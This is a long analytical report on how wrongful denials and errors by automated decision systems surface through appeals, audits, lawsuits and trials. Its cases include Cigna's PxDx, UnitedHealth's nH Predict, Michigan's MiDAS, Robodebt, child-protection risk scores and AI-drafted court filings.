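In traditional Medicare, where the government pays doctors and hospitals directly, appeal rates and outcomes vary widely by type of care. In 2022, people appealed just 1.5% of denials for medical equipment such as powered wheelchairs, and won 63.9% of those appeals. For regular non-emergency ambulance trips, they appealed 19.6% of denials and won 26.3% of those appeals. The minimum share of wrongful denials is therefore about 1% for equipment and 5% for ambulances. The ambulance figure is higher, despite the lower overturn rate, because people appealed far more of those denials. Since most denials in both programmes were not appealed, neither the overturn rates nor these minimums can establish which programme made more mistakes.

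Even fewer denials reach external review. Marketplace customers took at least 5,881 denials to external review in 2024, about one for every 14,000 denials. KFF could not calculate how many they won because the government withholds so many of the small counts. KFF cites a study of four states in which external reviewers overturned almost half of all the denials they examined and 30% of those for cancer genetic tests. These patients had persisted through at least one earlier refusal, so they may have had unusually strong cases.

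### Cigna's PxDx

Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors used PxDx to deny more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to company records that ProPublica obtained with The Capitol Forum. At that rate, 300,000 denials take about 100 hours. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in the same two months.

The system's designer, Alan Muney, told ProPublica that it identified claims Cigna had a right to deny, including claims for unneeded or harmful care. The usual review by a nurse and then a doctor could cost a few hundred dollars per denial, about as much as many of the tests, so Cigna had been paying for cheap tests without checking them. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the system's list and estimated that it would deny more than 17,800 claims a year and save about $2.4 million. That is about $135 per denial, so having a doctor read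 each file would probably have eliminated the saving.

Cigna (2023) called the coverage a misrepresentation and described PxDx as a way to pay doctors faster for a small number of relatively cheap procedures. In a longer reply, Cigna said that PxDx applied to about 50 tests and procedures and that the company automatically paid 94% of the claims checked this way. It also said that medical directors review the claims whose codes don't match, and that the software only sorts codes and uses no algorithms or artificial intelligence. Patients have already had the treatment by the time their claims are checked, and doctors in Cigna's network should not bill them for a refused test.

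Some of these points are fair. A refused bill for a blood test does less harm than a refused operation, and a doctor who entered the wrong code can correct it. Whether the matching software counts as AI also makes little difference to the patient. But the 94% figure does not show how many of the other 6% were wrong. The claim that doctors reviewed them is hard to reconcile with an average of 1.2 seconds each, unless "review" means something other than reading the file. When ProPublica asked whether doctors could reject claims without examining them, Cigna called that description incorrect but declined to elaborate.

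Cigna had estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial. At that rate, 300,000 denials would lead to 15,000 appeals. Even if every appeal succeeded, Cigna's appeal records would show errors in only 5% of the denials.

A lawsuit over PxDx has not yet established what the doctors did. In March 2025, a federal judge in California let part of it proceed but ruled that the patients had not yet alleged enough to support their claims for unpaid benefits, as Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025) reported. The two sides were still gathering evidence in August 2026, when they asked for more time in a *Joint Stipulation* (2026).

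### UnitedHealth's nH Predict

The dispute over nH Predict concerns sicker patients and more expensive care. The software comes from naviHealth, which UnitedHealth bought in 2020, and estimates how long a patient will need to stay in a nursing facility after leaving hospital. According to the *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), brought by patients and the estates of deceased patients, it does this by comparing a patient's age, diagnosis, living situation and physical abilities with records of six million others. The complaint alleges that UnitedHealth used these predictions in place of doctors' judgement, told staff to keep stays within 1% of the predicted length, and disciplined or fired those who didn't.

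The lead case concerns Gene Lokken, who broke his leg and ankle in a fall at 91. UnitedHealth stopped paying for his nursing care after about two and a half weeks of physical therapy, while his therapist's notes still recorded weakness and paralysis. His family appealed repeatedly and lost, then paid $12,000 to $14,000 a month until he died a year later.

UnitedHealth Group says that only doctors deny coverage and that they apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on nH Predict. The company employs about 2,000 care coordinators and 122 medical directors for this work. It says the software helps coordinators and families plan for the patient's discharge. Coordinators also use it to help set the date of their next review of whether a stay should continue, but they make the final decision on the date.

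Even on the company's account, the software can influence who gets a denial. A patient can lose coverage only when someone reviews the stay, and a prediction of a quick recovery could lead to an earlier review. How often the medical directors depart from the prediction matters more. The company's account is plausible if they often keep approving payment well beyond the predicted date, but if they almost never do, it would hardly matter that a doctor makes the final decision.

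#### The "90% error rate"

The complaint's best-known allegation is that nH Predict has a 90% error rate. It is based on a statement, made "upon information and belief", that more than 90% of denials are reversed on internal appeal or by an administrative law judge. This must mean more than 90% of the denials that patients appealed, because the same complaint says that only about 0.2% of denials are ever appealed.

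Suppose an insurer issues 100,000 denials. Patients appeal 200 of them (0.2%) and win 180 of those appeals (90%). Those wins prove that 180 denials, or 0.18% of the total, were mistakes, but they don't show how many of the 99,800 unappealed denials were wrong.

The 0.2% figure is also doubtful here, because it comes from KFF's analysis of marketplace plans in 2021. With the 11.5% appeal rate for Medicare Advantage, a 90% success rate would prove that at least 10.4% of denials were wrong. That would be a serious failing, and it is much easier to defend than the claim that 90% of denials were wrong. But 11.5% is an average for all types of care, and the rate for nursing-home stays may be quite different.

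The patients also allege that when an appeal reaches a judge, UnitedHealth usually defaults or agrees to pay, to keep its practices away from the courts. If so, some of the reversals show only that the company chose not to fight, as with the default rulings at Appeals Centre Europe, which further weakens the 90% figure. In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), UnitedHealth Group denies both allegations and adds that the 90% figure seems to come from data on the whole Medicare Advantage market.

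A reversed denial does not show that the software's prediction was wrong, because the reviewer overturns only the decision to stop paying. Testing the software would require comparing its predictions with how long patients needed care, not just how long they stayed. If the insurer stops paying on the predicted day and the patient can't afford to remain, the prediction will appear exactly right.

#### The lawsuit in late 2026

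A judge dismissed most of the claims in *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth* in February 2025 because federal Medicare law overrides them. The court will still consider a contract dispute over whether clinical staff and physicians made coverage decisions, as UnitedHealth promised in its plan documents. The patients could therefore win without anyone establishing how many denials were wrong.

In March, the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) gave the patients access to many of UnitedHealth's records. UnitedHealth must hand over documents about what nH Predict was for, whether its makers meant it to replace doctors' decisions, and how the company's AI review board oversaw it. It doesn't have to disclose the software's data, rules or source code. The order also cites a Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay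 more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The increase is consistent with the patients' account, but naviHealth's staff began reviewing this kind of care for UnitedHealth at the same time, so the figures alone can't show that the software caused it. The court postponed deciding whether nH Predict makes coverage decisions.

In August 2026 the parties were arguing over whether UnitedHealth could add a new defence, which the patients called unfairly late in *Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend* (2026). By early September the court had not decided whether to certify a class, which would let the named patients sue on behalf of everyone else. In *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, the magistrate judge, Elkins (2026), had given the patients until 31 December 2026 to request certification and wanted the case ready for trial in December 2027. Those dates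 may have changed, since Georgetown Law's list of filings includes several later scheduling orders.

### Why patients don't appeal

Many patients don't know their appeal rights. In a 2023 survey by KFF, only 40% of people with insurance believed they had a legal right to appeal to a government agency or an independent medical expert. Another 51% were unsure, and 9% thought they had no such right. Marketplace customers were the least likely to know (34%), compared with 45% of people on Medicaid, the public programme for people with low incomes, and 58% of those on Medicare.

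Ignorance of the right to appeal can explain only part of the difference in appeal rates. People on Medicare were less than twice as likely as marketplace customers to know about external appeals, but people in Medicare Advantage plans appealed denials nearly 40 times as often. The stakes probably matter more. Someone waiting for an operation has a strong reason to appeal, while someone whose insurer has refused a small bill may just pay it. Former Cigna employees told ProPublica that the company knew many patients would pay such bills.

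Serious illness makes it harder to appeal, and patients in nursing facilities have little time to do so. According to the *First Amended Class Action Complaint*, another patient, Carol Clemens, could say only a few words and could not walk unaided when UnitedHealth ended her coverage. She appealed and lost. At least three of the patients who were alive when the complaint was filed in April 2024, including Clemens, had died by September 2026.

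Waiting for an appeal also carries a financial risk, because a patient who stays in the facility may have to pay for the whole stay. A patient who goes home may benefit little from winning. The complaint quotes a hospital executive who said the full process can take two and a half years. Even patients who win may face another denial. Glennette Kell, who could not walk because surgeons had pinned her leg, won her first appeal in September 2023, but UnitedHealth had issued a new denial the day before, and she lost the appeal that followed.

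Having someone to file the appeal can make a large difference. When UnitedHealth refused to cover rehabilitation for Darlene Buckner after heart surgery, a hospital case worker appealed for her and won the next day. Patients who have already gone home, or whose doctors have no staff to spare, are less likely to get such help. Poorer and less educated patients may be the least likely to appeal, but the federal Medicare Advantage figures can't show whether they are, or whether they receive more of the wrongful denials, because the figures are totals for each insurer's contracts.

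### Medicare's WISeR pilot

Traditional Medicare has rarely required prior approval. In 2024 it handled about 2 requests for every 100 people, compared with about 170 in Medicare Advantage. On 1 January 2026 CMS began a pilot called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction), which requires approval for selected services in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. These services include skin substitutes for chronic wounds, implanted nerve stimulators and some treatments for back and joint pain. CMS says the pilot will test whether AI and other technology can help check requests for services that are prone to fraud or abuse. In March 2026, KFF noted that there was little public information about the technology.

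An earlier Medicare pilot suggests how CMS might judge this one. It required prior approval for regular non-emergency ambulance trips, saved about $650 million over four years, and met the conditions for nationwide expansion. But savings are a poor guide to accuracy, because refusing a trip saves the same amount whether or not the patient needed it. In 2022, after the expansion, successful appeals showed that at least 5% of ambulance denials were wrong.

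CMS's reports on prior approval for 2023 and 2024 appear to combine appeals against refused requests with appeals about payment for services already provided, so KFF could not update its figure for how often appeals overturn refusals. If CMS reports on WISeR in the same way, outsiders won't be able to tell even how many of its refusals were reversed.

The pilot is easier to evaluate than a national programme because patients elsewhere can still get these services without its approval. They can serve as a comparison group, like the defendants assigned to lenient judges in the bail studies. If nerve stimulator use falls in Ohio but not in similar states, researchers could estimate how many implants the new requirement prevented. They could then check whether Ohio patients needed more emergency visits or stronger painkillers. This would not identify individual mistakes, but it would include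 patients who never appealed and those whose doctors never requested approval.

### Appeals written by AI

KFF reports that companies are now promoting AI tools that help patients and doctors write appeals. These tools could remove some of the barriers to appealing. A language model can explain a denial letter, identify missing documents and draft a reply in minutes. It can also tell people that they have a right to an external review, which most of those surveyed did not know.

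More appeals would also provide better evidence about wrongful denials. Suppose such tools raised the appeal rate in Medicare Advantage from 11.5% to 30%, and the overturn rate fell from 81% to 60%. The minimum share of denials that were wrongful would have doubled, from 9% to 18%, even though insurers might present the lower overturn rate as proof that their decisions had improved. If the denials themselves had not changed, about 47% of the roughly 760,000 additional appeals would have succeeded, which would be the first real evidence about patients who currently accept a denial without appealing.

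A tool that writes a convincing appeal letter for any treatment could win some appeals that should fail, especially if the reviewer has no time to check the medical details. Reversals would then overstate the number of mistakes and be less useful as evidence.

Insurers would also have to pay for the extra reviews. At a couple of hundred dollars each, 760,000 more appeals would cost them about $150 million a year. Some might respond by denying less. An insurer such as Centene, which already reverses 95.5% of the denials that people appeal, would gain little from denials if most patients appealed them. Others might use software to decide the appeals as well. Software that relied on the same rules and records as the original decision would tend to uphold the same mistakes, so the extra appeals would reveal few of them.

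Patients could still go to an external reviewer, and AI could help them do that too. But an insurer can use software to issue denials more cheaply. Kell had to appeal again almost as soon as she had won. A tool that wrote her letters would have saved her some effort, but she would still have paid for her own care while she waited for an answer.

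## Benefit claims and child-protection reports

A patient whose insurer refuses to cover treatment gets a letter and can appeal. Some people screened by public agencies have less chance to object. Michigan used software to accuse unemployed people of fraud, and many learned of the accusation too late to appeal. When a child-protection hotline decides not to investigate a report, the child cannot appeal, and the family may never know that anyone called. In both settings, evidence of mistakes has tended to come late and from outside the agency.

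### Michigan's fraud accusations

In 2013 Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using a $47 million system called MiDAS (Michigan Integrated Data Automated System). The system decided whether people qualified for benefits and whether recipients had committed fraud.

A mismatch between a claimant's account and an employer's records could trigger an accusation. Federal appeals judges who later heard one of the lawsuits described how the software could create such a mismatch by spreading the wages an employer reported for a three-month period evenly over the weeks. Suppose someone earned $6,500 in the first five weeks, lost the job, and claimed benefits for the other eight. Spread over 13 weeks, the wages come to $500 a week, so the claimant appears to have hidden $500 in every week on benefits.

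The software then sent a questionnaire, often to an online account that the person had stopped checking after finding work. If no reply came within ten days, the software recorded a finding of fraud. The agency demanded the benefits back, plus a penalty of up to four times their amount, and could take the money from wages and tax refunds. Magesh and colleagues mention fines as high as $100,000.

Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* describes records, obtained by the Detroit Free Press, that point to a major fault in importing data. As a result, the software often accused people without all the information it needed.

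MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases of fraud between late 2013 and mid-2015, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). The state re-examined some of them and found that 93% of those accusations, at least 20,000, were wrong. The Associated Press (2017) reported that the 93% covers only cases the computer had decided. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency then began reviewing about 28,000 other fraud findings, presumably including many in which staff had played some part. By May 2017 it had reversed 47.5% of those it had reviewed that year, according to its *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017).

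These reviews let us check an overturn rate against a count of errors, which is rarely possible. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports that an earlier state audit found only 8% of appeals ended with the fraud finding upheld. The implied overturn rate of 92% almost matched the error rate for cases the computer had decided. Applying that rate to all 53,633 cases would give about 49,000 false accusations, but the total would be about 35,000 if the second review's 47.5% held for all the remaining cases. The appeals alone could not have shown which total was closer.

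The computer-only decisions continued for almost two years. Local journalists, claimants' lawyers and Steve Gray, an advocate for the unemployed, exposed the problem. By April 2016, FOX 17 had been reporting on innocent people accused of fraud for about a year, according to its article *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016). The agency had promised in autumn 2015 that employees would double-check the software's findings. State auditors criticised its notices in April 2016, and the 93% figure became public that December, more than three years after the first accusations. In 2022 Michigan agreed to pay $20 million to settle a lawsuit by people it had falsely accused.

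Someone accused of fraud loses money they already had, which gives them a strong reason to find a lawyer or call a television station. A claimant who is refused misses out on money they were hoping for, and may assume the rules didn't cover them. In both cases, though, a human looks at the matter only if the person objects. The auditors found that in 2014 the agency had not properly notified people of the accusations, so many missed the deadline to appeal.

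The same software may also have turned away valid claims, and those errors would have attracted less attention. Bridge Michigan reports that the share of jobless residents who qualified for benefits fell from 40% to 27% by 2019. Gray, whom a new governor appointed to run the agency that year, said the low rate "was baked into the system". The state had also tightened its eligibility laws in 2011, so the fall does not show how many people the software wrongly refused.

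### Australia's Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme made a similar mistake on a much larger scale. From 2015 the government compared the income that welfare recipients reported each fortnight with their yearly income in tax records. If the two differed and the person did not supply payslips, the software divided the yearly figure evenly across the fortnights and calculated a debt. Someone who worked for half the year and claimed benefits for the other half could appear to have been overpaid. As in Michigan, people had to prove the software wrong, sometimes with payslips from years earlier.

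Claimants, campaigners and journalists were publicising false debts by early 2017. That April, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, criticised the way the scheme treated people but did not rule on whether averaging was legal. Also in 2017, members of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals decided that debts based only on averaging had no legal basis. The tribunal did not publish those rulings. Instead of challenging them in a higher court, the government corrected the individual debts and kept the scheme until November 2019, when it conceded a test case in the Federal Court. By then it had claimed at least A$1.7 billion in invalid debts from about 433,000 people.

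Some individual appeals had therefore revealed the fault that affected everyone. The appeals were a good signal of error, but almost nobody outside the government and the tribunal could see them.

### Reports to a child-protection hotline

According to *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025), American child-protection agencies receive about four million calls a year, concerning a tenth of the country's children. Staff have minutes to decide whether to screen each call in, which sends an investigator to the family, or screen it out. Nationally, agencies screen in about half. When they screen a call out, they may offer a voluntary service, but often they do nothing.

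The claim here is the caller's report that a child needs protection. The screening staff are part of the gate, because they decide only whether anyone will investigate. The adjudicator is the investigator, who visits the family and decides whether the evidence supports the allegation. A wrongful rejection can leave a child in danger, but a wrongful admission also harms a family by putting it through an investigation that could end with a court taking the children away, so an agency can't simply screen in every doubtful report the way an insurer could pay every doubtful bill.

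Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, has used a risk score at this stage since August 2016. Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) describes the Allegheny Family Screening Tool as support for call screeners to use alongside other information. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) explains the procedure.

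State staff first sort each report. Those that allege abuse as defined in state law must go to an investigator. The county decides whether to investigate the rest, which mostly allege neglect. A screener reads the allegation and looks up everyone named in it in a county database that covers past reports, jail, courts and other services. The screener then runs the tool, which estimates, for each child in the home, the chance that a court will remove the child within two years if the county investigates. The tool converts these estimates to scores from 1 to 20 and displays only the highest.

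If the score is above 17 and a child in the home is 16 or younger, the screen shows a high-risk notice instead of a number. The county then investigates unless a supervisor agrees not to. If the score is below 11 and every child is at least 12, the screen shows a recommendation to screen the report out, which the screener can ignore without asking anyone. In all other cases, the screener sees the number and decides. Investigators never see the score. The county has changed these score and age limits over time.

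The tool does not use the allegation, so a family with a long official record can get a high score after a trivial complaint, and a family with no record can get a low score after an alarming one. Removal is also a narrow measure of danger, since some children need help but not a new home. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that hotline staff treated some reports as high-risk that a model trained to predict removals did not rate as high-risk.

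The tool's developers had 76,964 records but trained it only on the 46,503 reports that the county had investigated (Chouldechova, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues, 2018, *A case study of algorithm-assisted decision making*). Nobody knew what an investigator would have found in the other 30,461.

### When somebody calls again

Another call about the same child is the usual sign that a screen-out was wrong. Between April 2010 and May 2016, before it began using the tool, Allegheny screened out 52% of reports. Chouldechova and colleagues found that 53% of the children in those screened-out reports were reported again within two years.

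People make repeat reports for many reasons, and many of those reports don't call for an investigation, so the 53% figure isn't the share of screen-outs that were wrong. The tool originally included a second score that predicted repeat reports, but a county review of scored cases found it a poor guide to which ones deserved investigation. Pennsylvania also began requiring more kinds of people to report suspected abuse at the end of 2014, which increased calls whether or not more children were in danger.

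Repeat calls also miss some children. A worried teacher may report a pupil again within weeks, but a baby whom no outsider sees may never be reported again. Families who use public clinics and shelters meet more people who are required to report, so the same treatment at home may be more likely to lead to a second call about their children.

A series of calls can reveal more than any one of them. When the county reviewed cases that had ended in serious harm, it found many in which staff had screened out several calls in a row. Each decision was defensible, but the full history showed that the county should have intervened. Grimon and Mills calculated that most children first confirmed as victims in California between 2014 and 2019 had been the subject of an earlier report that nobody investigated.

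Rittenhouse and colleagues used a stricter signal, counting a screen-out as wrong if a court removed a child in the family within the next six months. After the tool was introduced, such cases fell from 1.50% to 1.17% of neglect reports about white children and from 3.02% to 2.70% of those about Black children. Investigations that confirmed no allegation fell by 18% for both groups.

Those results are encouraging, but the first measure counts only children who came to the county's attention again and whose situation was bad enough for removal, so it would also fall if fewer people called again. To check whether something besides the tool had reduced needless investigations, the researchers looked at abuse reports, which the tool does not affect, and found no similar fall. They could not run the same check for wrongful screen-outs because the county investigates every abuse report.

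Rittenhouse and colleagues also note that, at least before the tool, screeners did not learn what happened to families after their decisions, regardless of whether the county investigated. Screeners therefore had little chance to improve with experience.

### What staff did with wrong scores

A technical fault showed how far screeners relied on the tool. For part of the tool's first years, the software sometimes filled in zeros for facts that were in the database, so staff saw scores that were too high or too low. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, calculated the correct scores and compared them with decisions on 11,802 reports from before and after the tool's introduction.

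Staff took the tool into account. The share of reports they screened in stayed at about 45%, but they investigated more high-scoring families and fewer low-scoring ones. They also noticed many of the errors. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they screened in almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher and about 30% of the others. Among the families they then visited, investigators offered services to more than half of those whose correct score was higher and 15% of the others.

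Staff were less successful at catching scores that were too high. They screened in 66% of all reports marked for mandatory investigation and 57% of those marked by mistake. At lower scores, overestimates made little difference to their decisions.

The screeners had some advantages that later staff might lack. They could see the correct records in the database, and they had learned to read those records before the tool existed. Someone who has always worked with a score might not check the records. The study also measured most decisions against the corrected score, so it could not show how many children were in danger even though both the staff and the corrected tool rated them as safe.

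### The dispute about race

The tool's critics and developers disagree about whether it treats Black families more harshly. In Allegheny County, where 13.5% of residents are Black, over half of neglect and abuse reports involve a Black child.

Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*, compared staff decisions with a hypothetical rule of investigating every child the tool rated high-risk. Under that rule, the county would have investigated 67.9% of the Black children and 50% of the white children, a gap of 17.9 percentage points. Staff using the tool chose to investigate 50.2% of the Black children and 43.1% of the white children, a gap of 7.1 points. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022) gives an example of how staff reduced the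 gap, in which a worker dismissed a ten-year-old prison record as irrelevant to the current report.

That comparison is a little unfair to the tool, because the rule would have investigated 58% of all children, while the staff investigated about 47%. But the gap would still have been 11.7 points under a stricter rule that investigated only the 26% of children marked for mandatory investigation.

Rittenhouse and colleagues, two of whom helped build the tool, reply that the comparison is purely theoretical because the county never meant the tool to decide alone. They compared staff before and after the county introduced it, using 79,725 neglect reports from 2010 to 2019. The gap in screening rates fell by 3.3 points from 10.9. The gap in removals within three months also appears to have fallen by about half, although one of the two estimates is statistically weak.

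Both findings can be true, because a tool with a larger racial gap than its users could still make them more consistent, for instance by prompting them to investigate high-risk white families whom they would have passed over. The size of the improvement is less certain. In both studies, the gap was between 7 and 8 points after the tool was introduced, but Stapleton and colleagues' figures imply that it was only 7.8 points beforehand. They counted children instead of reports, and their data began in 2015 instead of 2010.

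Whether the tool is more accurate than staff is even less settled. Stapleton and colleagues first calculated that the tool alone would have been right for 51.0% of children and staff using it for 46.5%. After the county supplied corrected data, the order reversed, to 48.4% for the tool and 50.4% for staff. The researchers concluded that they could no longer say which was more accurate. Because the result reversed, it is not a sound basis for either replacing staff or dropping the tool.

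### A trial that used hospital records

Grimon and Mills used an outcome measure that does not depend on the agency's own actions. In a large Colorado county, they randomly chose the households for which teams deciding on reports could see a similar risk score. The trial covered 4,681 children from November 2020 to March 2022. The researchers then linked the children to statewide hospital records, which show injuries whether or not the agency investigated.

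Children whose teams could see the score had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. A broader index of possible harm, which also covered avoidable emergency visits and substance exposure, was 0.05 standard deviations lower, a difference that was barely statistically significant (p = 0.046). Teams screened in about 30% of reports with or without the score, so the improvement seems to have come from choosing different families. The score was the only planned difference between the groups, so this is much better evidence than a count of repeat calls.

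Hospital treatment for injuries is still an incomplete measure of mistreatment, because most neglect never puts a child in hospital and most injured children have not been mistreated. The trial shows that teams without the score missed some children they could have protected, but it does not identify those children. Teams with the score also investigated low-scoring Black children less often, without a detectable increase in harm, but fewer than 200 children in the trial were Black.

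The improvement did not come from following the score, since investigations of high-scoring children did not increase. Grimon and Mills suggest that a quick summary of a family's history left teams more time to discuss what had changed. Transcripts from another Colorado county fit that explanation. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) examined discussions of 207 reports, some with a score and some without, and found only two in which workers changed their decision because of a high score. Workers mostly ignored middling scores and explained away those they disagreed with. But a tool that workers seldom follow may also have no effect, and transcripts alone cannot show whether this one helped.

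### A popular tool that made no difference

The Colorado unemployment trial by Magesh and colleagues shows that an agency can easily misjudge a tool if it has no comparison group. The tool drafted questions for workers who had quit their jobs and for their former employers. Eight adjudicators worked through 200 past claims, with the tool in some weeks and without it in others. Six quality reviewers then compared pairs of questionnaires without knowing who or what had written them.

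All eight adjudicators called the tool useful, and six said they would use it regularly. Reviewers also preferred questions written by the AI alone to those the agency had originally sent, by 54% to 31%, with the rest tied.

Adjudicators with the tool finished an average of four seconds sooner than the control group, a difference that could easily be chance, and reviewers saw no clear difference in quality. The control group's questionnaires also beat the historical ones, by 56% to 26%. The old questionnaires were probably worse because busy staff had written them during a backlog. The trial's adjudicators had no queue waiting, knew that somebody would check their work, and may have been more skilled than average.

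Half the adjudicators thought the tool saved time, so their satisfaction was a poor guide even to speed. The tool may have helped some of them. Two said it often suggested topics they would have missed, and reviewers strongly preferred the questions those two wrote with it. This is promising for inexperienced staff, but two people are too few to be sure.

The team used a small version of Llama 3 that could run on the state's own secure computers. A current model might write better questions, but comparing it with old files would still attribute the effects of unhurried work to the software. The trial also measured the quality of questions, not whether adjudicators then made the right decisions, so it can't show whether the tool would prevent wrongful refusals.

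The same caution applies to Allegheny's before-and-after figures. Screeners may have read files more carefully because they had a new tool and knew researchers were studying it.

### How late the evidence came, and whom it covered

| Signal | Delay | Whom it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Another hotline call | Days to years | Children whom few outsiders see |
| Journalism | About 18 months for MiDAS | People without a striking or provable story |
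| State audit or ombudsman | Two and a half years for MiDAS, under two for Robodebt | People affected by a fault that the investigators did not examine |
| Lawsuit | About four years for Robodebt, nine for a MiDAS settlement | People who do not know they were wronged, unless others sue for them |

Journalists exposed MiDAS first, but news reports cannot establish an error rate. The 93% error rate came from the state's own review, after outsiders had made the problem hard to ignore. Lawsuits were slowest, although a class action can eventually compensate people who never complained. An official investigation can cover everyone if the investigators ask the right question, but the Australian ombudsman did not ask it.

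These signals favour people with a visible loss, such as a worker whose tax refund disappears. An eligible worker who accepts a refusal may not know that anything is wrong, and a neglected toddler is too young to complain. Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026), in *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, studied 43 disputes over AI systems and found that individuals usually object after suffering a tangible harm. Public-interest groups can take up harms that are spread thinly or hard to trace. The study covered only systems that somebody had challenged, so it can't show how many equally bad systems have gone unchallenged.

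## Courts facing more filings than judges can read

The disputes over MiDAS and Robodebt both ended up in court, often the last place where people wronged by an agency's software can get a hearing. But judges also have limited time, and more Americans are suing without a lawyer, which gives courts a stronger reason to screen cases before a judge reads them.

Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, studied more than 4.5 million federal civil cases, excluding those brought by prisoners. For almost two decades, about 11% of cases involved someone representing themselves. The share was still 11.4% in fiscal 2023, then rose to 14.5% in 2024 and 16.8% in 2025. The number of these cases rose from an average of about 23,000 a year to 41,490. Nearly all the growth came from plaintiffs.

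These cases took no longer to finish than before, but they generated more paperwork. By mid-2025 the average case had 23.3 entries in the court's records in its first 180 days, up from 16.9. Because there were also more cases, total entries per court rose by 158%. Only Congress can create more federal judgeships, and federal courts cannot turn cases away in bulk.

### The evidence that AI is responsible

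Shah and Levy point to the timing of the rise, which followed the release of capable chatbots, and to the kinds of cases involved. Self-representation grew sharply in areas such as civil rights and foreclosure, where much of the work is writing a clear account of what happened, but barely changed in areas such as patents, which require sustained expertise. The growth was also nationwide, with filings in all but six states above their highest annual level before chatbots.

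Shah and Levy ran AI-detection software on 1,600 complaints, the documents that start a lawsuit. It flagged 1 of the 800 from 2019 to 2022, but 10.5% of those from 2025 and 18% of those from early 2026. They don't claim to have proved that AI caused the rise in lawsuits. Everyone gained access to chatbots at about the same time, so there was no comparison group without them.

Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* argues that economic hardship and politics could explain much of the increase. Household debt was growing, and people who can't pay their bills can't afford a lawyer. In 2025 the federal government also cut back its consumer-protection and civil-rights enforcement, leaving more people to sue on their own.

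The political explanation may explain part of the jump in 2025, but not the rise in 2024. Financial hardship fits some of the evidence poorly. Creditors sue people who fall behind, so hardship should have produced more self-represented defendants, but the number of such defendants in federal court fell. Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, also found that the share of self-represented plaintiffs with a fee waiver, which courts grant to people who can't afford to file, fell from 42.3% to 35.9%.

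Georgetown Law also distrusts the detection software, partly because the software's benchmark included no legal writing. False alarms can't explain the increase if the software flagged only one in 800 complaints filed before chatbots were available. But the sample included complaints written by lawyers, so the 18% figure isn't the share of self-represented people who use AI.

Any single estimate of AI drafting in court filings calls for caution, because results can vary widely with a detector's settings. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses*, published in November 2026, describes a detector that flagged between 10% and 98% of the same complaints, depending on its settings. The Stanford researchers calibrated their own method on filings that cited invented cases, a strong sign of AI use. They found signs of AI drafting in more than a third of the 2026 complaints they examined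 from Santa Clara County, California, up from almost none in 2022. AI use in court filings has clearly grown, but these figures don't measure how many people would not have sued without it.

### More lawsuits, but how many good ones?

If AI makes suing easier, one might expect the extra cases to be weaker. Shah and Levy found little sign of this in cases that ended within 180 days:

| Outcome for self-represented people | Before AI | After AI |
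|---|---|---|
| Case dismissed | 60% | 63% |
| Lost | 19% | 13% |
| Settled | 20% | 23% |
| Won | Under 1% | Under 1% |

Self-represented litigants are losing less often and settling more, as Georgetown Law stresses. But a plaintiff whose case is dismissed also gets nothing, and dismissals and losses together fell only from 79% to 76%. The figures also seem to include defendants, who made up about 19% of self-represented cases before chatbots and 9% in 2025. Some of the fall in losses may reflect the smaller share of defendants.

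The number of settlements is more encouraging than the percentages, because it rose from about 390 a quarter to more than 900. Defendants sometimes settle weak claims to save money, but some of those 500 additional settlements probably went to people with good claims who would not otherwise have sued.

None of these outcomes shows what share of the claims were valid. A judge may dismiss a good claim because the complaint left out a necessary fact or the plaintiff sued in the wrong court. Cohen-Sasson found that judges dismissed 61.1% of complaints that showed signs of AI drafting and 53.6% of the others, although the AI-flagged complaints cited more law. The underlying claims may have been weaker, or a chatbot may have supplied citations when the plaintiff needed advice about evidence. Either way, a screener should not treat a polished complaint as a sign of a strong case.

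Counting filings doesn't settle the question either. Suppose a court has time to read 1,000 complaints a year and used to receive that many, 200 of them valid. Filings then rise to 1,800. The number of valid complaints rises to 360 if the new ones are valid as often as the old ones, but stays at 200 if the new ones are all invalid. In both cases, the court must leave 800 complaints unread. If it chose them at random, it would miss about 160 valid claims in the first case and 89 in the second. So even if AI had added only invalid claims, poor screening would hurt people who would have sued anyway.

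### How courts already ration judges' time

Shah and Levy suggest sending simple cases to magistrate judges, lower courts or special triage procedures. They also mention a new court that would triage the simplest cases mostly with AI. State courts, which handle more than 90% of American cases, have been moving in this direction for decades, mostly with staff instead of software.

In Philadelphia, a case without major disputes may not reach a judge until a pretrial conference many months after filing. Until then, staff called civil case managers assign it to a track, run conferences and issue scheduling orders. Engstrom and colleagues cite accounts that as many as 90% of cases in some family courts end without a judge's direct involvement. Officials such as commissioners and magistrates handle them instead.

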